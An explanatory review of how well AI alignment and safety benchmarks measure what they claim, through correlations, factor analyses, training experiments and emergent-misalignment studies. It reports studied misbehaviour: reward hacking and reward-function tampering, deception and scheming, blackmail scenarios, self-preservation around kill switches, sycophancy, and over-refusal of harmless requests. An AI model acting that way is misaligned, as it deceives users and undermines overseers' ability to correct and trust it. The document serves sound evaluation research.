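More capable models might do better on many alignment tests simply because they understand the situation better. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case that this confuses safety research. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, which was the first principal component of its scores on 12 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and common sense. They then correlated this with the models' scores on safety tests, reversed where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

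| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm to other characters | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to measure capability, while tests of propensities may not. On MACHIAVELLI, the correlation with capability was −0.50, which is moderately strong and means that more capable models tended to score worse. As in TextQuests, this may be because better players have more opportunities to do damage. Ren and colleagues count the correlation as low because they were looking for tests on which scores improve with capability.

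If two tests have only capability in common, their correlation is the product of their correlations with capability. MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy would then correlate at about 0.33 (−0.50 × −0.67), even if they measured no shared disposition. MACHIAVELLI and ETHICS would correlate at −0.41, and a tester might wrongly conclude that models with better moral knowledge choose to behave worse.

In Petrova and Burden's study, the general factor correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many capability benchmarks, across the 19 models that had both scores. Capability could account for about 52% of the variation in the factor, although the small sample makes the 95% confidence interval wide, from 16% to 78%. Petrova and Burden didn't recalculate the correlations controlling for capability. If each behaviour is related to capability only through the general factor, controlling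 for capability would reduce the mean correlation from 0.54 to about 0.36. That is still more than three times OpenAI's figure, so capability probably explains only part of the difference.

Jagadeesh and colleagues did make this adjustment, using tests of science, mathematics and programming. The mean correlation fell from 0.107 to 0.063, and the average accuracy of the leave-one-out predictions fell from 0.288 to 0.165. Both stayed above the range expected by chance.

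These adjustments for capability may remove real differences in disposition, because a developer with the money to train a very capable model can also spend more on safety training.

The relationship between capability and a disposition can also change. Sycophancy loads at 0.885 on Petrova and Burden's general factor, so more capable models were almost certainly less sycophantic in their tests. Ren and colleagues found the opposite. Developers may have trained newer models against sycophancy, or models may respond differently to the two kinds of test.

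The more recent work by Wang, Han and colleagues supports this caution. They measured capability with two tests of knowledge and reasoning. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks across 20 models. It correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios across 21 models, but this weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the sample to 40. They found no stable relationship between capability and safety.

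Even the choice of scoring rule can change how strongly two tests correlate. R-Judge's usual score had a correlation of 0.76 with a knowledge test. When Wang, Han and colleagues rescored the same answers by counting only how often models recognised safe runs as safe, the correlation fell to 0.16.

### Three factors that match three kinds of scorer

A larger study found that scores on safety benchmarks were related, but through several factors rather than one. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight benchmarks and based their factor analysis on 134 models. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data badly. Three factors explained 77%, and the researchers named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

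The refusal factor explains why a single safety score can mislead. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model can therefore raise its scores on the first two by refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

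The other two factors are harder to interpret, because the benchmarks also group by the way they score answers:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Scorer | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned LLM | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge | Refusal strictness |
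| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | LLM judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |

Five benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests, but they fall under three different factors. A benchmark's type of scorer predicts its factor better than its subject does. AdvBench shares a factor with the only other benchmark scored by looking for set phrases. This could be a coincidence, since there are only eight benchmarks and the scorers were grouped after the result was known. But the factors named "truthfulness" and "contextual harm" may partly reflect methods of scoring. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues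 describe the factor names as summaries that still need validation.

A shared format doesn't always produce a single factor. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports one dominant factor in MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, and interprets it as a shared refusal mechanism. But *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that one dimension could not adequately describe models' results even on HarmBench alone. Method variance may plausibly explain a general factor, but testers have to check for it in each suite.

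### Sorting the correlations by format

Neither Petrova and Burden nor Jagadeesh and colleagues separated the effects of disposition from the effects of method. Petrova and Burden used the same judge and pipeline for every behaviour, so all 666 of their correlations are between different traits measured in much the same way. Jagadeesh and colleagues varied the format, but averaged all the pairs.

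OpenAI's scores would allow a better analysis. The researchers could label each evaluation by format, such as fixed options, written answers or agent tasks, and calculate the mean correlation separately for same-format and different-format pairs.

The published average could arise whether format produces nearly all of the shared structure or makes no difference. Suppose there were 11 evaluations in each of those three formats, giving 165 pairs within formats and 363 between them. The overall mean correlation would be 0.107 if the mean were 0.30 within formats and 0.02 between them, but it would also be 0.107 if every pair had that same correlation.

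Pairs that measure the same disposition should go in a separate group:

| Pairs of tests | If a general disposition causes the correlations | If the format causes them |
|---|---|---|
| Different dispositions, same format | Clearly positive | Clearly positive |
| Different dispositions, different formats | About as high | Near zero |
| Same disposition, different formats | At least as high | Near zero |

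Shuffling the format labels among the evaluations would show how large a gap between the groups could arise by chance. The analysis should also control for model capability, since its effect would otherwise look like a general disposition in this table.

Petrova and Burden could instead use a different scorer for each behaviour, by correlating sycophancy scores assigned by Claude with honesty scores assigned by GPT-5.2. They had three judges score about 450 conversations, which is only 2% of the total and averages less than one conversation per combination of model and behaviour. They would need to have many more scored, and both sets of scores would still depend on the same scenario pipeline.

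Self-preservation was the one exception to Petrova and Burden's general factor, with a loading of −0.113, which suggests that the type of question matters. They take the negative loading to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preserving behaviour. However, their rubric gives the highest score to a model that supports keeping its own kill switch, so a negative loading means that models with better overall scores did slightly worse on this test. With 24 models, −0.113 is also indistinguishable from zero.

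The published self-preservation example is a self-report question about whether the model would want its kill switch removed, while the start-up scenario tests what the model does under pressure. The correct responses also differ, because the model should resist the user in the start-up scenario, as in many of the others, but accept human control in the kill-switch scenario. A model that generally resists users could therefore do well on most of the benchmark without doing well on self-preservation. Scenarios in which the user is right to push back would help test this.

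### A general factor and the validity of one test

Even if a general factor survived these checks, it would not show that a sycophancy test measures sycophancy. Petrova and Burden measured sycophancy with only one method, so their analysis provides no evidence of that test's convergent validity.

Their correlations make it harder to show discriminant validity. Sycophancy's loading of 0.885 means that the general component accounts for 78% of the variation in sycophancy scores. The remaining 22% includes both random error and anything specific to sycophancy. The highest correlation in the study, 0.936, is between deception and boundary erosion (whether a model resists requests that gradually become more inappropriate), so the benchmark barely distinguished these two behaviours across the 24 models.

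This would be acceptable if the tester wanted to measure general alignment and treated the 37 behaviours as samples of it, as an intelligence test samples vocabulary and arithmetic. It is a problem for anyone who reads the sycophancy score as a measure of sycophancy in particular. To support that reading, the score would have to correlate more strongly with an independent sycophancy measure than with the other behaviours in its own benchmark, and many of those correlations are already very strong.

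Some pairs of OpenAI's evaluations do test convergence. Perez and colleagues' sycophancy questions correlated strongly with an internal test of harmful sycophancy, and two tests of whether models admit that they lack information also agreed. Two tests of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, did not agree. Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared the evaluations with their own trait scores. DeceptionBench correlated most strongly with planning for possible harm (0.91), not with truthfulness. With 13 models, the order of the traits could easily be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that DeceptionBench measures deception specifically.

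Wang, Han and colleagues found the best evidence that chat and agent tests of one disposition converge. AgentHarm measures willingness to help with harm through tool use, and StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests that the researchers combined with jailbreaks, measures it through written replies. After adjusting for capability, they found that scores on the two tests correlated at 0.72 across 19 models, compared with 0.13 between AgentHarm and avoiding blackmail and leaks.

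The correlation of 0.72 is much more encouraging than the 0.13 between chat refusals and forbidden tool calls in Gupta and Saha's five models, but it is imprecise. When Wang, Han and colleagues allowed for similarities between models from the same developer, the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests also used OpenAI models as graders, and AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe.

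## Experiments that change a disposition and watch several measures

Released models differ in developer, age, training data and capability, so a correlation between test scores across 20 of them has many possible causes. An experiment can remove most of these differences. A researcher trains one copy of a model to be more sycophantic and another copy on comparable harmless data, then gives both the same tests. Every valid measure of sycophancy should differ between the copies, and measures of unrelated dispositions should not.

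The factor model for a score also works for a change in the score:

change in score = (a × change in disposition) + (m × change in method) + error

Suppose every measure loads 0.8 on its disposition and 0.4 on its format. Training that makes a model one standard deviation more sycophantic would raise its likelihood score, free-text score and behaviour rate for sycophancy by 0.8 each. Training that only taught the model to choose "yes" in multiple-choice questions might instead raise the likelihood format factor by one standard deviation. That would raise the likelihood scores for both sycophancy and power-seeking by 0.4 and leave scores in the other formats unchanged.

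Training usually changes more than the disposition it targets. It can also make a model refuse more often, become more capable or write in a style that LLM judges rate highly, and any of these can change many scores at once. A single pair of copies also tests only one model and one training run. A measure that detects a large trained difference may still be too coarse to rank released models that differ only slightly.

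### OpenAI's training for beneficial traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues followed their correlation analysis with a training experiment. They had a language model write conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), in 12 fields. Each conversation came with criteria for a good reply. In an engineering conversation, for example, a good reply might propose rolling out a risky firmware update in stages.

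They then trained two copies of a model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. For one copy, the new conversations replaced 5% of the usual training data. The baseline copy was trained on only the usual data, with the same amount of computing.

On new conversations of the same kind, the baseline scored 0.406 and the trait-trained copy 0.607. The researchers also ran 53 evaluations that came from different sources than the training data. The trait-trained copy did better on 44 of them, and the mean improvement was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 regressions were statistically significant.

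The evaluations that improved include the MACHIAVELLI text games and two agent tests, PropensityBench and AgentHarm. Deceptive tool use also fell, although the training didn't explicitly target tool use. These results are encouraging for convergence, because rewarding good conversation changed scores in different formats.

EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, two tests of reward hacking, had disagreed across OpenAI's 13 released models. But the trait-trained copy improved on both School of Reward Hacks and a variant of EvilGenie. The earlier disagreement could therefore have come from the small sample or from other differences between the models. Or the training may have changed two separate tendencies.

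A narrower version limited the new conversations to health. The model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations, with 14 significant improvements, one significant regression and a mean gain of 11.3 points. On impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In another version, the conversations left out health and science, and the model still improved on health evaluations. These models can't have been learning only the facts or habits of one field.

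### What the evaluations share with the reward

An evaluation can cover a new field and still use much the same method as the training. The training rewarded written replies that met written criteria, and several of the evaluations also grade written replies. HealthBench, for example, uses criteria written by physicians. A model that learned to state its uncertainty and mention risks could score higher on many such criteria. MACHIAVELLI is better evidence of convergence because its score depends on labels attached to the actions a model chooses, not on how the model explains them.

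Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the conversations alone produced the gains. They trained another copy of the model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This copy did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained copy improved significantly on seven. So the reward mattered, but the gains could still reflect a style of reply that both the reward and the evaluations favour, rather than the traits themselves.

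The researchers acknowledge that the evaluations may depend on the same underlying tendencies as the training, and they regard this as part of their hypothesis. A validity study is meant to find this kind of overlap, but it is difficult to show that what the evaluations and the training share is a disposition.

More frequent refusals could also explain the better scores, since the refusal rate across the alignment evaluations rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only the replies where neither copy refused. The trait-trained copy still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 across all 20. However, seven of the 20 tested the trained traits themselves. The published scores work out to an average gain of 0.199 on those seven and 0.061 on the other 13.

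Some measures of deception barely moved in this comparison:

| Evaluation | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trait-trained | Change in score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in the model's reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |
| Anti-scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Multimodal deception | 8.3% | 15.9% | +0.011 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Reward hacking in impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |

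More refusals could explain much of the apparent improvement in the first two rows, but not the improvement in coding, where refusals fell. The anti-scheming result also depends on the scoring method. In a separate analysis of how easily a monitor could detect misbehaviour, the share of misaligned runs fell from 68.0% to 39.4%. The 10-point rise in refusals could explain only about a third of that drop, so the two analyses presumably count different things.

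The trait-trained copy also became more capable, gaining 4.7 points on a graduate-level science test and 7.1 points on a software engineering test. Jagadeesh and colleagues present this as evidence that the training does no harm, but it complicates validation because some of the alignment gains could come from the increase in capability. They report capability scores for the baseline and the trait-trained copy but not for the copy rewarded for helpfulness, which would have been a useful comparison.

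The gains were smaller on prompts taken from real use. The trait-trained copy did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations built from such data, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. Given the overall mean of 9.1, the average gain on the other 37 was about 11.5 points. The training may have made the model better at recognising tests, or real conversations may leave less room for improvement.

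The experiment provides little discriminant evidence. It trained 15 desirable traits at once, and almost every alignment evaluation was supposed to improve. The capability tests came closest to being measures that should have stayed the same, but scores on two of them rose significantly. A stronger test would train one trait, such as truthfulness, and specify in advance which other scores should not change.

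### Narrow harmful training that spreads

Training can also make many measures worse. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model (training it further, usually on a small dataset) on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads it to misbehave elsewhere. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original finding by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some answers advocated eradicating humanity.

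Jagadeesh and colleagues produced the effect by fine-tuning models to give bad medical advice. They compared the trait-trained model with one that had not yet had reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each score fell.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |
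| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |

HealthBench scores fell by similar amounts in the two models, but answers about alignment worsened more than six times as much in the first. Whether two measures change together therefore depends partly on the model's earlier training, and convergence in one model may not hold in another. The comparison can't show which part of that training mattered, because the first model had received no reinforcement learning of any kind.

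### Self-assessment after misalignment and realignment

If harmful training changes how a model behaves, a valid self-report should change too. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, using GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions. They fine-tuned separate copies of each model on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Then they fine-tuned the copies again on correct answers or secure code to undo the damage. Counting the three originals and the models from both stages, this gave 15 models.

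The researchers measured harmfulness from replies to 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. GPT-4.1 scored ten replies to each prompt, and only the most harmful reply counted. They measured the model's intentions by describing situations and having it choose between a harmless and a harmful option.

The self-assessment used four formats to ask the model whether it was, for example, harmless or harmful. In three of them, the model chose one of the two words, gave a rating on a scale, or gave a number. In the least direct format, it answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for one of the traits.

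All three measures were close to zero for the original models. These are the averages after each round of training, on a scale where 1 is the most harmful:

| Measure | Trivia, misaligned | Trivia, realigned | Code, misaligned | Code, realigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of replies | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Stated intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-assessment | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

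Across the 15 models, harmfulness correlated at 0.79 with self-assessment and at 0.90 with stated intentions. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that models can give informative signals about their own safety. The 0.79 correlation is far above the average of 0.09 that Contreras found, but training had made these models differ from one another much more than his did. The 15 models are also versions of only three original models.

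The measures agree less well on the size of a change than on its direction. Realignment mostly restored the trivia models' self-assessment to its original level, but their replies remained more than half as harmful as before realignment. A developer who relied on self-assessment would have thought the repair nearly complete. The gap was mainly in the two smaller models, as the full GPT-4.1's harmfulness score fell from 0.80 to 0.18.

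Some of the gap may come from counting only the worst of ten replies. A model that gives a harmful reply 10% of the time has a 65% chance of giving at least one harmful reply in ten attempts. Such a model could accurately describe itself as mostly harmless and still get a high harmfulness score.

Another weakness of the trivia results is that a model that has learned to give wrong answers may also give one when asked whether it is harmful. Its self-rated harmfulness would then rise without any self-knowledge. This would help explain why the trivia models chose harmful intentions so much more often than the code models. Asking the trivia models harmless questions about themselves, such as which company made them, would show how often they answer falsely. The code models are better evidence for self-knowledge because their training data contained no false answers to questions.

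Vaugrante and colleagues average the four self-assessment formats into one score for each trait. Comparing the formats would make better use of the design. If the choice of language shifted as much as the ratings did, a habit of picking bad-sounding words or high numbers would be less likely to explain the shift.

### Eight behaviours with matched controls

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to find out which behaviours change in emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 harmful datasets, which gave 104 models. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained matched controls on the same prompts with good answers. The tests cover eight behaviours with 3,202 prompts, and they removed prompts on the same subject as the training data.

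Two LLM judges scored the replies. The researchers expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model gave sycophantic answers 20% of the time before training and 60% afterwards, the shift would be 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50.

| Behaviour | Shift after harmful training | Shift in controls |
|---|---|---|
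| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.042 | −0.021 |

The study's main strength is its controls, which hardly changed on most behaviours, so neither fine-tuning in general nor the subject of the prompts can explain the results. Deception rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 23 for anti-human sentiment and 21 for abusive content. It seems to have changed most under the study's formula because models already deceived in 40% to 70% of replies before the training, which makes the denominator small.

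Harmful training can also make a model less competent. For hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, the judge compares each reply with a reference answer, so a model that has forgotten a fact may look dishonest. Ministral 3 14B had the largest average shift (0.565) and lost 6.7 points on capability tests, and Domingues and colleagues warn that lost capability may explain part of that shift. But Gemma 3 4B lost nearly as much capability and had an average shift of only 0.217. Across all the fine-tuned models, capability loss correlated only weakly with shifts in the four behaviours (−0.27 to −0.04), so it is unlikely to be the main cause of those shifts.

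The eight behaviours mostly changed together. After the researchers subtracted each dataset's average effect, one component explained 77.5% of the remaining variation. This looks like a general disposition to misbehave, but it could also reflect how much each model learns from fine-tuning. Qwen3.8 27B barely changed on any behaviour, including those that two of the datasets trained directly. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method may have had little effect on its unusual architecture. A model that doesn't learn will change little on all eight behaviours, which raises the correlations between them regardless of what the behaviours have in common.

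Models with the same overall score can still differ on specific behaviours. The usual test for emergent misalignment has eight open-ended questions and is scored by the share of misaligned answers. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on that test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of EMERGE's behaviours.

All these results come from written replies. EMERGE also includes three methods for comparing the probabilities of an aligned and a misaligned answer. One compares option letters, another averages over every token in each answer, and the third compares the first token where the answers differ. Domingues and colleagues released these methods but report no results from them. Running them on the same 104 models would show whether likelihood scores shift when written answers do.

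### What else changes when training targets sycophancy

One of EMERGE's datasets trains models to be sycophantic. This makes it a discriminant test, because sycophancy should rise a lot and unrelated behaviours should rise little. Averaged over the eight models, sycophancy shifted by 0.38, while the five other behaviours with enough prompts to measure shifted by 0.33 on average.

By Campbell and Fiske's standards, this is a poor result. The sycophancy figure is imprecise because it comes from only 71 prompts, but the other behaviours clearly changed. Sycophancy training may really have broad effects, as training on insecure code does.

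But the tests overlap. The anti-human prompts ask the model whether it agrees with statements that favour AI power or independence from oversight. Many of the abusive-content prompts do the same with toxic statements. A model trained to agree could fail both without being hostile to people. The deception prompts pressure the model to deny a fact, so a model that gives in to pressure would fail those too.

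EMERGE measures sycophancy with three sets of prompts, and their scores shifted by very different amounts across the other harmful datasets. The score for matching a user's political views shifted by 0.248, the score for accepting a user's wrong answer by 0.125, and the score for abandoning a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" by only 0.005. The three sets share a format and judges, so the difference more likely comes from the situations they describe. Either the sets measure different tendencies, or the last one is insensitive to this kind of training.

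Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to be more sycophantic and found that they also became more sensitive to signs of an evaluation. Their test gives the model programming questions alongside text in the style of either an AI researcher or an ordinary user. The system prompt tells the model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, if it suspects it is being evaluated. The score reflects how well the type hints separate the two styles.

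A more sycophantic model might also just follow the system prompt more carefully. Repeating the test with a neutral cue, such as telling the model to add type hints when the text mentions food, would help separate instruction-following from evaluation awareness.

Baek and colleagues argue that models may sometimes misbehave in tests because they infer that researchers want an interesting result. If so, training a model to be sycophantic could raise its rate of deception or power-seeking in an obvious test without changing its behaviour in ordinary use. A researcher would then see several measures move together and might mistake sycophancy for a general disposition to do harm.

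## Why such studies are rare and how one would be run

If several measures change together after sycophancy training, researchers must measure several dispositions in several formats on the same models to find out why. They seldom collect such data, partly because they seldom check one test against another.

### How often researchers check their tests

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. Of these articles, 53.4% gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. The standard was lenient, since using realistic programming tasks counted as evidence. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and those comparisons did not necessarily check whether the benchmarks ranked models alike. Only 16.0% used statistical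 tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Alignment benchmarks made up 8.1% of the sample, so these percentages mainly describe other kinds of benchmark.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Some studies covered more than one property, which gave 25 pairs of study and property. Three of the researchers scored the construct validity of each pair, and the majority score counted:

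| Construct validity | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Reasonable | 7 |
| Proceed with caution | 15 |
| Insufficient | 3 |

To score "reasonable", a study should define its construct precisely, distinguish it from neighbouring constructs, address alternative explanations and agree with other measures. But the rubric waives the last requirement if a study is too new to have other measures to compare with and its authors acknowledge this. The seven "reasonable" scores therefore don't mean that seven tests have shown convergence.

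The scores are also fairly rough. All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 scores, which include scores for two other kinds of validity. Agreement corrected for chance was only 0.24, or 0.67 with a statistic better suited to cases where most scores fall in one category. The raters weren't fully independent, because they could see lists of possible problems generated by language models. Uuk and colleagues deliberately chose influential studies, so the counts don't estimate how common good validation is in the field.

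### The nearest studies

Two searches of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no study that measured the same dispositions by likelihood scores, written answers and agent behaviour in the same models. The searches weren't exhaustive, so such a study may exist.

Researchers have compared the formats two at a time. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that found mismatches between token probabilities and forced choices, between forced choices and free replies, and between what models say and what they do. But these studies used different models and constructs, so their results can't be combined to work out how all the formats relate. If likelihood scores correlate at 0.6 with written answers, and written answers at 0.6 with agent behaviour, the correlation between likelihood scores and behaviour could still be anything from −0.28 to 1. To find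 out, a study would have to measure all three on the same models.

Several studies have used part of this design. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) gave dozens of models both self-report questionnaires and tasks. It paired items so that a real trait would push the two answers in opposite directions, while a habit such as agreeing with statements regardless of content would push them in the same direction. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared questionnaire answers with the probabilities of generated text. Contreras built a multitrait-multimethod matrix, but from two self-report questionnaires, and measured behaviour through chat replies. Gupta and Saha's team compared chat with tool use, but in only five models.

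*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. It ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety, labelled each benchmark with the concept it was meant to measure, and correlated the benchmarks' rankings of the models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated weakly. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations that were close to zero or negative.

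Desai and colleagues then tested whether a shared concept or a shared scoring format better predicted how strongly two benchmarks correlated. They used the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they distinguished only between LLM judges and all other scoring, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer helped predict the correlation.

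Some of this format effect may be a difference in subject. If judges scored mostly refusal benchmarks, and exact matching scored mostly reasoning and comprehension benchmarks, then grouping benchmarks by scoring method is nearly the same as grouping them by subject. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with other refusal benchmarks, but a single case is weak evidence of a format effect. The bias benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison because several have separate versions for race and gender. Scores for race and gender on the same benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for gender on two different benchmarks, as in the method-dominated matrix.

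As Desai and colleagues acknowledge, the study still isn't fully crossed, because they had to use existing benchmarks unchanged. It also has no agent tasks.

### What gets in the way

Most of the following obstacles are documented. Nobody seems to have asked researchers why they haven't run the full study, so it is an inference that these obstacles are the reason.

**Hidden probabilities.** Contreras could get token probabilities for only seven of his 25 models. It is unclear how much this has discouraged other researchers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every probability. For closed models, a tester can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. Alexander and Kling drew ten answers per question, which gives a standard error of about 0.15 when the model is evenly split. A hundred draws would reduce it to 0.05. Sampling works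 badly for rare answers, though. A model that gives an answer 1% of the time has a 37% chance of never giving it in 100 draws, so it may look the same as a model that would give it once in a million.

The shortage of independent models is well documented. Researchers can enlarge a sample with checkpoints (copies saved during training) and fine-tuned variants. Domingues and colleagues made 104 models from eight. But related models resemble each other, and Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns against treating them as independent observations. He recommends methods such as multilevel models, which separately estimate differences between and within model families.

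The correlation across models from different companies and the correlation among one company's models can have opposite signs. Suppose one company's three models have likelihood scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for sycophancy and approve 6%, 5% and 4% of faulty plans as agents. Another company's models score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and approve 16%, 15% and 14%. The correlation across all six models is 0.85, so the test is good at telling the companies apart. But within each company, models with lower scores approve more faulty plans, so anyone who used the test to choose between two models from the same company would pick the worse one.

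**Some harmful actions almost never happen.** In a study by Denison and colleagues (2024), reviewed by Uuk and colleagues, models rewrote their own reward function in less than 1% of runs, even after training that led up to it. If the true rate were 0.5%, a test of 200 runs would have a 37% chance of recording no cases. A tester can instead increase the pressure in steps, for example by making the user more insistent at each of five levels, and record the level at which the model first takes the harmful action. The tester can also count a milder act, such as keeping access after a task ends, instead of a severe one, such as copying credentials. Either method may change what the test measures, so the tester needs some models that commit both the mild and the severe act to show that one predicts the other.

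**Costly agent runs.** Desai and colleagues left out multi-turn tasks to limit computing, and their single-turn tests still took about 1,050 hours on H200 chips, a type of high-end processor. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed use only isolated, single-turn exchanges. Short tasks with mock tools keep the cost down, and a pilot study can show how many runs are enough. If differences between models account for a share *s* of the variation between single runs, the average of *k* runs has a reliability of

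reliability = *k* × *s* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *s*)

Zhao and colleagues report this share for each of their agent habits. It is 0.36 for how unpredictably an agent switches between kinds of step, so a tester would need eight runs to reach a reliability of 0.80. It is only 0.11 for how often an agent goes from reflecting to executing, which would take 33 runs. Measuring rare harmful acts as reliably will usually take far more.

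**Shared judges.** If the same LLM judge scores chat replies and agent runs, its biases affect both. For this reason, Contreras used human ratings as his main criterion, with about three per reply. Software can often check the outcome of an agent run without a judge, for example by testing whether the old database still exists. Where a judge is unavoidable, researchers have to compare its scores with human ratings. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found six papers that reported no checks for eight tasks in which a language model did the measuring.

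**No agreed definition.** Bean and colleagues' review found that 47.8% of the benchmarks that defined their phenomenon used a contested definition. Uuk and colleagues count the blackmail scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment* as evidence about three properties: agency, self-preservation and strategic deception. The three raters each gave a different score for whether the scenarios validly measure deception. A researcher can't settle what "deception" means for everyone, but can specify which act counts, in what circumstances, and what the definition leaves out. Lin recommends renaming or refining a construct that fails validation.

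**Checking old tests may bring little credit.** *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre lists misaligned incentives among nine problems with AI benchmarks. One plausible reading is that researchers get more credit for new benchmarks than for checking old ones, but this is an inference. *Validating LLMs in social science* suggests that researchers in that field may give validation a low priority even though they have suitable methods. Some researchers do check old tests, as *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* does for HarmBench. Conferences could ask for evidence of validity when they accept a new benchmark, and shared data would make it easier to provide. Desai and colleagues released every answer and score, so the developer of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the results.

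### Three dispositions in three formats

Suppose a research group wants to know whether likelihood scores can stand in for agent runs when measuring sycophancy, power-seeking and caution. It defines each disposition by a difference between two versions of a situation:

| Disposition | Test version | Control version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user praises a faulty plan | The user gives no opinion of the plan | How much more often the model approves the plan in the test version |
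| Power-seeking | One of two permissions gives far more access than the task needs | Both permissions give the same access, under the same names | How much more often the model takes that permission in the test version |
| Caution | The next step can't be undone | The next step can be undone | How much more often the model asks before taking the step in the test version |

Subtracting the control removes habits that affect both versions equally, such as a tendency to say yes or a preference for one option's name. It doesn't help with a model that barely uses tools, which would approve neither version of the plan and so score zero for sycophancy. The group therefore adds some sound plans and excludes any model that doesn't approve most of them.

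The group writes each situation once, as a list of facts and a request. In the database example, the facts are the new server, the unchecked copy, the Friday deadline and the user's opinion. The request is to review the plan and put it through if it is sound. The group then turns the list into three tests:

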